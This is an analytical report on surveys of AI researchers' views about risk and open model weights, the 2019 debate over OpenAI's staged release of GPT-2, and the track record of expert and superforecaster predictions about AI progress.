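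Of these researchers, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks greater. That supports LeCun's guess about a silent majority, although researchers can trust AI in general and still want strict rules for the most powerful models. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*, four in ten disagreed that companies should develop AI as quickly as possible, and only 29 per cent agreed.

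O’Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing some answers in as many as three. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) at 9.9 per cent and misinformation at 8.8 per cent. Concentration of power accounted for 3.9 per cent, and existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, for 3.4 per cent.

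The team presents this last figure, rounded to 3 per cent, as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in the media and in policy. It is one, but its size depends on how the team drew its categories. Alignment and control, the worry that AI will not do what people want, is a separate category with 4.0 per cent. "Advanced AI", unspecified "safety" and the loss of human agency together have another 4.6 per cent. Combining these with extinction would give up to 12 per cent, more than for malicious use. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, its own article for a wider audience, published by Responsible AI UK, the team acknowledges that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story". Concentration of power would similarly grow to as much as 9 per cent if it included complaints about technology companies and the profit motive.

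Malicious use, Hinton's main argument against open weights, came up nearly three times as often as concentration of power, one of LeCun's main arguments for them. This doesn't show that respondents favor closed models, since criminals also misuse closed ones. One answer in the malicious-use category listed "profit-hungry corporations" among the people to fear. Tech Brew adds that the survey's fieldwork predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and brought a large jump in ability.

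### How the question shapes the answer

Surveys that seem to contradict one another have often just asked different questions. A researcher can think extinction possible and still worry most about fake news. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 272 experts choose their top three concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 risks. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked people who work on language processing whether they agreed that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible this century. In UCL's own survey, the answers changed greatly when respondents could tick harms on a list.

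| Worry | Named as the one top worry (UCL) | Answer to a different question | Who asked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 9% | 77% ticked it on a list of harms | O’Donovan and colleagues |
| Concentration of power | 4% | 24% put it among their top three | *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* |
| Catastrophe | 3% | 36% agreed that it was plausible | *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* |

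These figures are all correct, but they depend on how the question was asked. A list reminds people of risks they would not have thought of, and letting them choose three produces higher percentages than letting them choose one. Someone choosing three of 24 risks at random would pick each one 12.5 per cent of the time. Because an advocate can quote whichever column supports their argument, an official who sees a percentage should ask to see the survey question that produced it.

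Small changes in a question's wording can change researchers' forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Other respondents were asked the same about every occupation, and their 50 per cent date was 2116. Since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close, but Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of nearly 70 years. Answers also varied with the question's format. Respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put the 50 per cent point for "every task" 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

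### A quarrel about method

On extinction, journalists most often quote the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, who work with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The survey received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question.

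O'Donovan and colleagues think the way Grace's team framed its questions undermines the findings. They object that the survey treated researchers as having privileged access to the future and asked them for probabilities. In their view, this reveals very little about how uncertain or divided the field is, and it excludes people who think about risk in other ways. They also point out that AI Impacts concentrates on existential risk.

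Katja Grace, who leads the survey, had already answered many such complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her defence is mostly about who replied. Her team invited everyone it could reach at the six venues, around 20,000 people, and 15 per cent took part. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. Respondents were paid, and 95 per cent of those who answered one question finished the survey. Her team also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, but they were only around a tenth of the population, so the effect was small. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the danger.

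Grace compares her survey's 15 per cent response rate with UCL's 4 per cent, and notes that UCL discarded a fifth of its completed surveys. Both figures match UCL's own numbers. UCL required respondents to have ticked a consent form. But the difference in response rates matters less than the dispute suggests, because non-response bias scales with the share of people who did not answer, which was 85 per cent in one survey and 96 per cent in the other. Grace's work on non-respondents is the better argument. O'Donovan and colleagues report no comparable check for the UCL survey, and they accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

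Her most interesting evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. So activists who flocked to the survey can't have produced the headline number. But the result also supports UCL's complaint. People who had barely considered the subject gave the same answer as everyone else, so the figure probably reflects little expertise.

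Grace concedes that the forecasts are rough, and notes in her paper that her respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. She argues that the forecasts are still useful, because policymakers are acting on guesses about the future whether or not they admit it, and because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried. Non-response doesn't weaken the evidence against that claim. At least 37.8 per cent of her respondents gave a 10 per cent chance or more to outcomes as bad as extinction. That is about a thousand published researchers, or at least one in twenty of those invited, even if everyone who didn't respond was unworried.

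### Who counts as an expert

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, says in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI and ethics. She ignored her own invitation, as she usually does with requests for extra work from strangers. She suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers and people eager to be heard.

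A survey's result can depend on which experts it includes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compares how AI safety researchers, academics and engineers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On whether people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 and the other two groups 3.27 and 3.57. If the other two groups are counted equally, the combined average falls below the neutral 3 once safety researchers make up about 23 per cent of the sample. A pollster could therefore move the average from mild agreement to disagreement by inviting more safety researchers.

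There is no neutral way to choose which researchers' views should count most. Safety researchers have thought longest about catastrophe, but many entered the field because they already feared it. Engineers know how the systems behave but may never have considered how someone could abuse them. Officials can at least ask for results by group, since a single average doesn't show how much weight each group received.

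Many AI researchers seem to hold a mixture of views that none of the three laureates represents. A survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that 76 per cent thought it unlikely that enlarging current systems would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. That is close to LeCun's view, but the median answer in the 2023 survey put the odds of catastrophe at a level that LeCun would call absurd and Hinton would see as a reason to act. The heads of AI companies are further from the middle of the profession, since the median member of one expert panel expects significantly slower progress than they do (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The median view can be wrong, and most of these answers date from 2025 or earlier.

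### Asking about openness directly

The UCL survey included the statement "Advanced AI models should be open-source," and most respondents agreed. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left "open source" undefined because people dispute its meaning, and they warn that the answers depend on how each person understood it. Some may have had published code in mind, others downloadable weights, and others just a free product. Someone who supports publishing a model's code could agree with the statement and still want the weights kept private.

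*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) was an earlier, much smaller survey on a narrower question. In it, 51 of 92 invited experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society rated 50 practices that the laboratories might adopt. On average, 85 per cent agreed with each practice. "No unsafe open-sourcing" was among the five that drew the most disagreement, but only 13.7 per cent, or about seven people, disagreed with it. The number was so low partly because hardly anyone favours an unsafe release, and the experts differ mainly over which releases are unsafe. The organisers also chose whom to invite, so the result can't be generalised to the whole field.

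Björkegren cites a 2025 poll on the website YouCongress in which "AI experts" split over banning future open-source models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. About half apparently opposed a ban, even though the question assumed the models were dangerous. Björkegren doesn't say how many experts took part or who chose them, so it would be unwise to base policy on the poll.

The title of *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (Rao, Payan and colleagues, 2025) can mislead too, because the survey of 2,385 people concerned the openness of reviews of scientific papers, not of AI models. Even within peer review, support depended on what would be made public. Over 80 per cent wanted to publish the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1 per cent wanted to publish rejected manuscripts.

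No survey published by early December 2026 appears to have asked a well-drawn sample of researchers a clear question about open weights. When a witness tells a committee that "most AI scientists" favour or oppose publishing weights, the best available support is UCL's undefined statement from 2024.

### How much a majority is worth

If a good survey did exist and found a large majority on one side, how much weight officials should give it would depend on conditions that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, set out in 1785. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge separately, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If 4,260 researchers each have a 51 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If each has a 49 per cent chance, that falls to about 10 per cent.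 When members of a group tend to make the same mistake, a larger group makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

So it matters whether researchers are better than a coin toss on the particular question. Most of them, like the three laureates, are not experts on ransomware or pathogens and may be repeating what they have read in the news. There is a hint of this in the study of 272 experts, who rated the severity of only those risks within their expertise but could name top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth for severity. One explanation given in the study is that people outside a specialty respond to whatever risks are most familiar.

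Researchers can speak reliably about their own work, including how often they need a model's weights and what they could not do through a programming interface. They also have a stake in whether models are released openly, because a university that can't afford to train a large model benefits when a company gives one away.

A government could get better evidence for little money. Grace's team offered about 2,000 respondents $50 each, or some $100,000 in all. For a similar sum, officials could ask machine-learning researchers what they use model weights for, and ask security specialists whether GLM-5.3 has changed the attacks they see. The survey could then name a specific model and ask both groups whether it should be released immediately, after outside tests, after a delay, or not at all.

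## The warning about GPT-2 in 2019

Surveys of researchers' views on publishing models can't show who turns out to be right, but the early dispute over releasing GPT-2 is old enough to check. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model and withheld its largest version for fear of misuse. Nine months later, OpenAI published that version too. LeCun and others now cite the episode as evidence that warnings about open models are hype.

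### How OpenAI released it

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, a small fraction of what leading models have now, and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. It also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water, and only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar subjects.

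On 14 February OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2 and withheld the training data, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It wrote in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it could "imagine" people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, post fake or abusive content on social media, and produce spam or phishing messages. It didn't estimate how likely any of this was. It called the decision an experiment and said, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped to give the field time to discuss how to publish such work.

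The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press and does not appear in the announcement. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, so their stories all appeared on the same day. In their headlines, Wired called GPT-2 a text generator "Too Dangerous to Make Public" and the Guardian told readers to "brace for the robot apocalypse".

OpenAI then published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. It gave selected research partners the larger versions early so that they could study the risks.

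### The argument at the time

Three days after the announcement, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, published *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He considered GPT-2 good work but "science-as-usual", an advance he would expect from any of tens of other laboratories "in a month or two", so he couldn't see what OpenAI achieved by withholding it. He did not deny the danger, and had worried about machine-written text since 2015, when he trained a network to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. When a reader pointed out that OpenAI wanted to buy time for a discussion, Lipton replied that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for one.

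The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, objected mainly to the way OpenAI withheld the full model. It said OpenAI had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment and had given journalists access that it denied to academics. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for fake news, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model.

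In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that governments have to restrict chemical weapons, but that Photoshop lost most of its power to deceive once everybody knew about it. He considered GPT-2 a deceptive technology like Photoshop and wanted OpenAI to publish it, though he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end.

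Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019) that GPT-2 "probably won't break the internet" but "could make it a much worse place". He mainly feared that companies and governments would use it to fake grassroots support with endless varied comments that no filter could catch. He also thought researchers should practise making release decisions on "lower-consequence examples" before more dangerous models arrived.

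Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) but ended undecided. He estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000, which a government trying to swing a foreign election could easily pay but many of the people who might build defences could not. But he thought a couple of months' warning would help everyone prepare. He was "sure it will be used maliciously", a more confident prediction of harm than OpenAI had made.

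### What the delay revealed

OpenAI's account of the nine months is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). It includes two studies in which Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believe the model's writing. For the first, they hand-picked the most readable outputs. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles.

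The second study left out the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a New York Times report on the seizure of a North Korean ship. For each version, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Mean credibility score |
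|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not tested |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The two largest versions differed by 0.19 points, which was not statistically significant, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to publish the largest. Kreps and McCain expected that a larger sample would have made the difference significant. The comparison also measures only the added risk beyond the August version, which OpenAI had already published and which accounted for more than three-quarters of the rise from 6.07 to 6.91. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written the story.

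OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95 per cent of the time. In August it had estimated that a practical system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. To see why, suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of each kind. It would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts would come from real people. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, fewer than one in ten would.

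Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California showed that misuse was possible. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements, and it produced new propaganda that mostly matched the intended ideology. OpenAI looked for actual misuse by watching public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed using GPT-2 for spam or phishing, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had written any code for it. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention had prompted them. In November OpenAI announced that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

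### Was it a false alarm?

OpenAI conceded part of this charge when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". The headlines' warning that the model was too dangerous to make public proved wrong, since OpenAI made it public within the year.

But the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence about the warning OpenAI actually gave. The public had only the smaller versions until November. OpenAI could watch open forums but not intelligence services, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. In *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) explained why a period without visible misuse proves little. Malicious users must first notice a new ability, then turn it into a usable tool, then find it worth using. A technique for changing faces in live video had existed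 for three years without anyone making it into an easy product, so the lack of misuse showed mainly that it was still hard to use.

Suppose a worried expert had put the chance of visible misuse in those nine months at 20 per cent, and a sceptic had put it at 2 per cent. Seeing none multiplies the odds that the worried expert is right by 0.80 ÷ 0.98, or 0.82. An official who started out thinking each was equally likely to be right should lower the worried expert's chance only from 50 to 45 per cent.

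OpenAI's warning can't be scored without more information. The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. If no serious misuse followed, a 90 per cent forecast of it would score 0.81, which is terrible, and a 5 per cent forecast would score 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. OpenAI's phrase "We can also imagine" is compatible with both. OpenAI also gave no deadline and didn't define how much misuse would count.

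The delay also makes the warning hard to test, because the warning concerned what would happen if OpenAI published the full model in February 2019, and OpenAI didn't. Perhaps the danger was always small, or perhaps the delay gave people time to adapt. The November release doesn't settle this, because by then the public had heard nine months of warnings and researchers had built detectors.

Some of the critics' predictions are easier to check. Connor Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) concerns a copy of the full-sized model that he trained while a student in Munich. He had finished it by June, about four months after the announcement, but thought it would have less impact than the original and decided not to publish it. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and students at Brown University published a similar model that month. Howard's guess of at least a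 couple of months was sound. Lipton was right that others could do the same work, but somewhat optimistic about how soon. The delay apparently gave the public about six months before someone else released a comparable model.

### Was the caution reasonable?

A cautious decision can be right even if the harm never comes. Let p be the probability of serious misuse after an immediate release, L the damage it would do, d the share of that damage that a delay would prevent, and C the cost of the delay. Delay is worthwhile if

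p × d × L > C.

If the damage would be 100 times the loss from waiting and a delay would prevent a fifth of it, delay is worthwhile whenever p, the probability of damage, is above 5 per cent. A developer facing many such cases with p at 6 per cent should wait every time, even though 94 per cent of them would have caused no damage without a delay.

Lipton argued that if others would soon publish the same thing, a delay prevents almost nothing. In that case d is close to zero, and no plausible p can justify the delay. Hugh Zhang thought secrecy would leave the public easier to fool, which would make d negative. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, used GPT-2 as their example of a divided field and separated beliefs about risk, about whether withholding works, and about the future. Beliefs about the future matter because a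 weak model can be worth practising on if much stronger ones are coming soon.

That last consideration is the best argument for what OpenAI did. Other developers copied its caution, including Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a similar model that wrote fake news. The delay also had drawbacks, including lost research and the tools that hobbyists might have built, but unlike a release it could be reversed. Reversibility alone would justify withholding every model forever, so a developer also needs some estimate of p and d. OpenAI published neither. Given what it knew in February, a short delay was defensible, and even Hugh Zhang would have accepted one, but the way OpenAI announced it was much harder to defend.

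### Was it right about later models?

Some defenders of the warning say it came too early, and OpenAI's forecasts give them some support. In November 2019, OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable. Solaiman and colleagues also expected misuse to require less skill, and thought easy-to-use services could let unskilled people do harm, though they couldn't say when. Models have since improved greatly, and GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks.

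But OpenAI's 2019 list was about deceptive and abusive text. It included phishing but not software that breaks into computers, so GLM-5.3 can't show that the original warning was right. The forecast about easy-to-use services also applies to closed products, which are usually the easiest to use, so it is little help in deciding whether to publish weights. More generally, if people can always transfer a warning to the next model, no outcome will count against it.

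### How people cite it now

On 22 November 2026 LeCun wrote on X that Dario Amodei's "spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers" so that governments would outlaw open models. Amodei worked at OpenAI in 2019 and now runs Anthropic. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban.

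Motives aside, the GPT-2 episode does not fit this charge well. Amodei co-wrote the announcement with six others, and it asked governments to monitor AI's effects and measure its progress, not to prohibit anything. OpenAI then published the weights while Amodei still worked there. LeCun has better grounds for the word "hyping", given the embargoed briefings and the thin analysis of risk.

Two days later, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) retold the story in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). According to the article, OpenAI had called the model too dangerous, but New Scientist judged the fears overblown the next day, and the scores of 6.72 and 6.91 showed almost no difference in the ability to deceive. The scores are accurate, but they compare two versions of GPT-2, so they can't show that either was harmless. In the earlier study, readers found the model's articles nearly as credible as real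 ones.

People who favour caution can't claim GPT-2 as a success either, because nobody has shown that the delay prevented any harm. But the case gives officials good reason to ask for warnings specific enough to turn out wrong. For example, OpenAI could have given a 10 per cent chance that, within a year of full release, a large social media company would remove a network of 1,000 accounts posting GPT-2's text. A second probability, for the same event after a nine-month delay, would have shown how much OpenAI expected the delay to help.

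## How well scientists and forecasters have predicted AI progress

OpenAI put no numbers on its warning about GPT-2, but several prominent scientists have made predictions about AI that anyone can now check, and forecasting projects have collected thousands more. An official who can't follow the argument between Hinton and LeCun can't use these predictions to decide which man to trust, because the records of individuals are too short. Groups have longer records, and most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

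### Choosing the predictions

Selective quotation can make any famous scientist look foolish. A fair comparison uses predictions that have a date, that outsiders can check, and that come from both sides of the dispute. Whoever compiles the list should ideally do so before looking up the outcomes, or it will include too many memorable failures.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a public scorecard of predictions by well-known people. By September its editors had settled five of 11 forecasts and marked four as failures, all of which had predicted too much too soon. But the editors choose the "loudest" predictions, which are mostly bold. The one success was also a bold forecast, that by 2025 AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A scorecard of cautious forecasts from the same years would have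 included many that underestimated progress.

### What named scientists predicted

In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The podcast Data Skeptic also quotes his caveat, which people usually leave out, that "it might be ten years".

The number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to a count cited by AI Forecast Ledger. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience for Hinton's remarks, notes that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025. He separates Hinton's prediction that software would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on how hospitals, insurers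 and regulators work. Most of the software looks for one finding in one type of image, and radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis.

In 2016, Hinton predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. AI Forecast Ledger marked him wrong because the radiology workforce grew, although his forecast was about how well software would perform. The five-year version was also wrong about performance. The ten-year version, which ended in late 2026, is harder to judge because AI does well on some narrow tasks but has not taken over the job. The Decoder reports that Hinton has since conceded that he looked too narrowly at image analysis and expected change too quickly, though he thinks the general direction was right.

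Andrew Ng, who disagrees with Hinton about openness, was no better at predicting AI's effect on radiologists. Applied Radiology's *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* quotes his remark that a specialised radiologist might be in greater danger from machines than his own executive assistant. Hinton has also underestimated AI progress. He said in 2023 that until recently he had thought AI would take much longer to overtake people.

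Yann LeCun made his clearest checkable prediction in a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that if someone pushes a table, an object resting on it moves too, and that no text explains this because everybody knows it. He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, even a "GPT-5000". Language models have answered such questions correctly since at least 2023. The prediction should count as a miss because LeCun chose the example and said "never", although many newer models also train on images, and one puzzle doesn't settle whether text alone can teach a machine how the world works. The question is in his own field and bears on his case for openness, since he expects language models to level off.

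In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who warns about powerful AI and sells closed models, said that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in "three to six months". If he meant all code, he was wrong. That October he said the forecast had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it works with. He could narrow the forecast afterwards because he hadn't specified whose code he meant.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) estimates that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI could arrive by 2030, so he has some stake in the claim that sceptics were wrong, but he also lists his own forecasting errors.

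Hinton, Bengio and LeCun made their biggest bet together when they kept working on neural networks after most AI researchers had lost interest. They were right, and the method came to dominate the field after 2012. LeCun has recalled that within eighteen months of the first papers on speech recognition, nearly every phone's speech recogniser used a neural network. The bet had no deadline, so it meets the selection rule only loosely, but nobody disputes the result. It is good evidence that all three can see promise in a method that others dismiss. Because they were all right, it gives an official no grounds for preferring one of them.

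Many of these scientists' best-known statements on openness can't be scored for accuracy. In a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else", but he gave no date or measure of danger. No outcome would contradict Bengio's April 2026 warning that open models "could" become more dangerous than Mythos. Hinton's comparison of open weights to bombs on sale at Radio Shack isn't a prediction.

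### Scoring probabilities

Officials can measure how wrong a forecaster's probabilities are by comparing many forecasts with what happened. One measure is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, if a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 30 per cent of them.

Averaged over n forecasts, the Brier score measures calibration and usefulness together:

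BS = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] ÷ n,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten events, and three of them happen. Ana gives each event a 30 per cent chance. Ben gives a 60 per cent chance to five events, including the three that happen, and a 0 per cent chance to the other five.

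| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Events that happened | 3 × (0.3 − 1)² = 1.47 | 3 × (0.6 − 1)² = 0.48 |
| Events that did not | 7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.63 | 2 × (0.6 − 0)² + 5 × 0 = 0.72 |
| Brier score | 2.10 ÷ 10 = 0.21 | 1.20 ÷ 10 = 0.12 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated. Ana gave every event a 30 per cent chance, and 30 per cent of them happened. Ben gave the events he thought likelier a 60 per cent chance, and 60 per cent of those happened. Ben scores better because he could tell which events were likelier. An official who hears only that an expert is "well calibrated" should ask whether the expert gives different events different probabilities.

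Researchers analyzed about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms and found that the collective forecasts of large crowds generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (reported in EconoTimes, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains*, 2026).

A few people are also consistently better at forecasting than the rest. Superforecasters are generalists who finished at the top of long forecasting tournaments, originally the best 2 per cent in one that American intelligence agencies funded. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper on the limits of such methods, gives Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. Tournament questions, such as whether a country will enter a recession within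 a year, are much narrower than the question of whether governments should let companies publish model weights.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and disease. They forecast 172 questions, argued with one another and revised their answers. By mid-2025 the organisers could settle 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

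| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. If each figure is treated as a yes-or-no forecast, the specialists' Brier score on these four questions is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, where lower is better. Answering "50 per cent" each time would have scored 0.25. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had seen the same pattern in forecasts he commissioned from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), progress on the MATH benchmark fell in the far tail of his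 forecasters' predictions.

The specialists' lead on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology that happened to prove right in that field, so officials should be cautious about treating it as a reason to trust specialists over generalists. The specialists also expected faster progress in green technology than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

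Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate group was 0.18 standard deviations, well within what chance produces. Educated members of the public did far worse. Individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. The median of all their forecasts did much better than a typical participant, but still not better than extending the trend. An official who can consult only one scientist gives up that advantage of numbers, and should at least ask where the trend line points. (Trend lines fail too. Doubleword's had open models catching up with closed ones on 3 December 2026.)

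The organisers also compared each person's short-run accuracy with their view of the dangers by 2100. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so these results gave officials no reason to favour the worried forecasters over the relaxed ones, or the reverse.

### A panel that keeps answering

The same institute has surveyed a larger group every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The organisers also put the questions to superforecasters and the public. Because the surveys are repeated, researchers can see whether forecasters learn from their mistakes, which they can't do with a single tournament.

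The panel has mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of ability. In mid-2025 its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 31 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of that year and 75 per cent by the end of 2030. Todd reports actual scores of 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On a set of 15 difficult programming problems, the median expert in late 2025 forecast a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of the problems, or 33 per cent, soon after the survey closed. With so few problems the exact score means little, but the median expert had expected it to take five years.

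The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The median expert gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. On 8 September 2026, a year after the survey, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

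A success in 2026 doesn't refute a 60 per cent chance by 2040, but it makes the 10 per cent for 2027 look like a poor forecast. Other forecasts were further off. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. The median forecast from 17 people on Metaculus (2024), a forecasting site, was December 2035. That question was stricter, because it required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Sceptics on the expert panel had argued that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and several thought success would need an entirely new kind of AI.

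One of the better clues about AI progress came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his team was close to solving a Millennium problem and might do so within a year or 18 months. A rival solved one after 20 months. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says the remark influenced him more than anything else. He put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2030 at 40 per cent, twice the panel's median. But such remarks are not always reliable. Elon Musk wrongly expected AI to be smarter than every human by the end of 2025.

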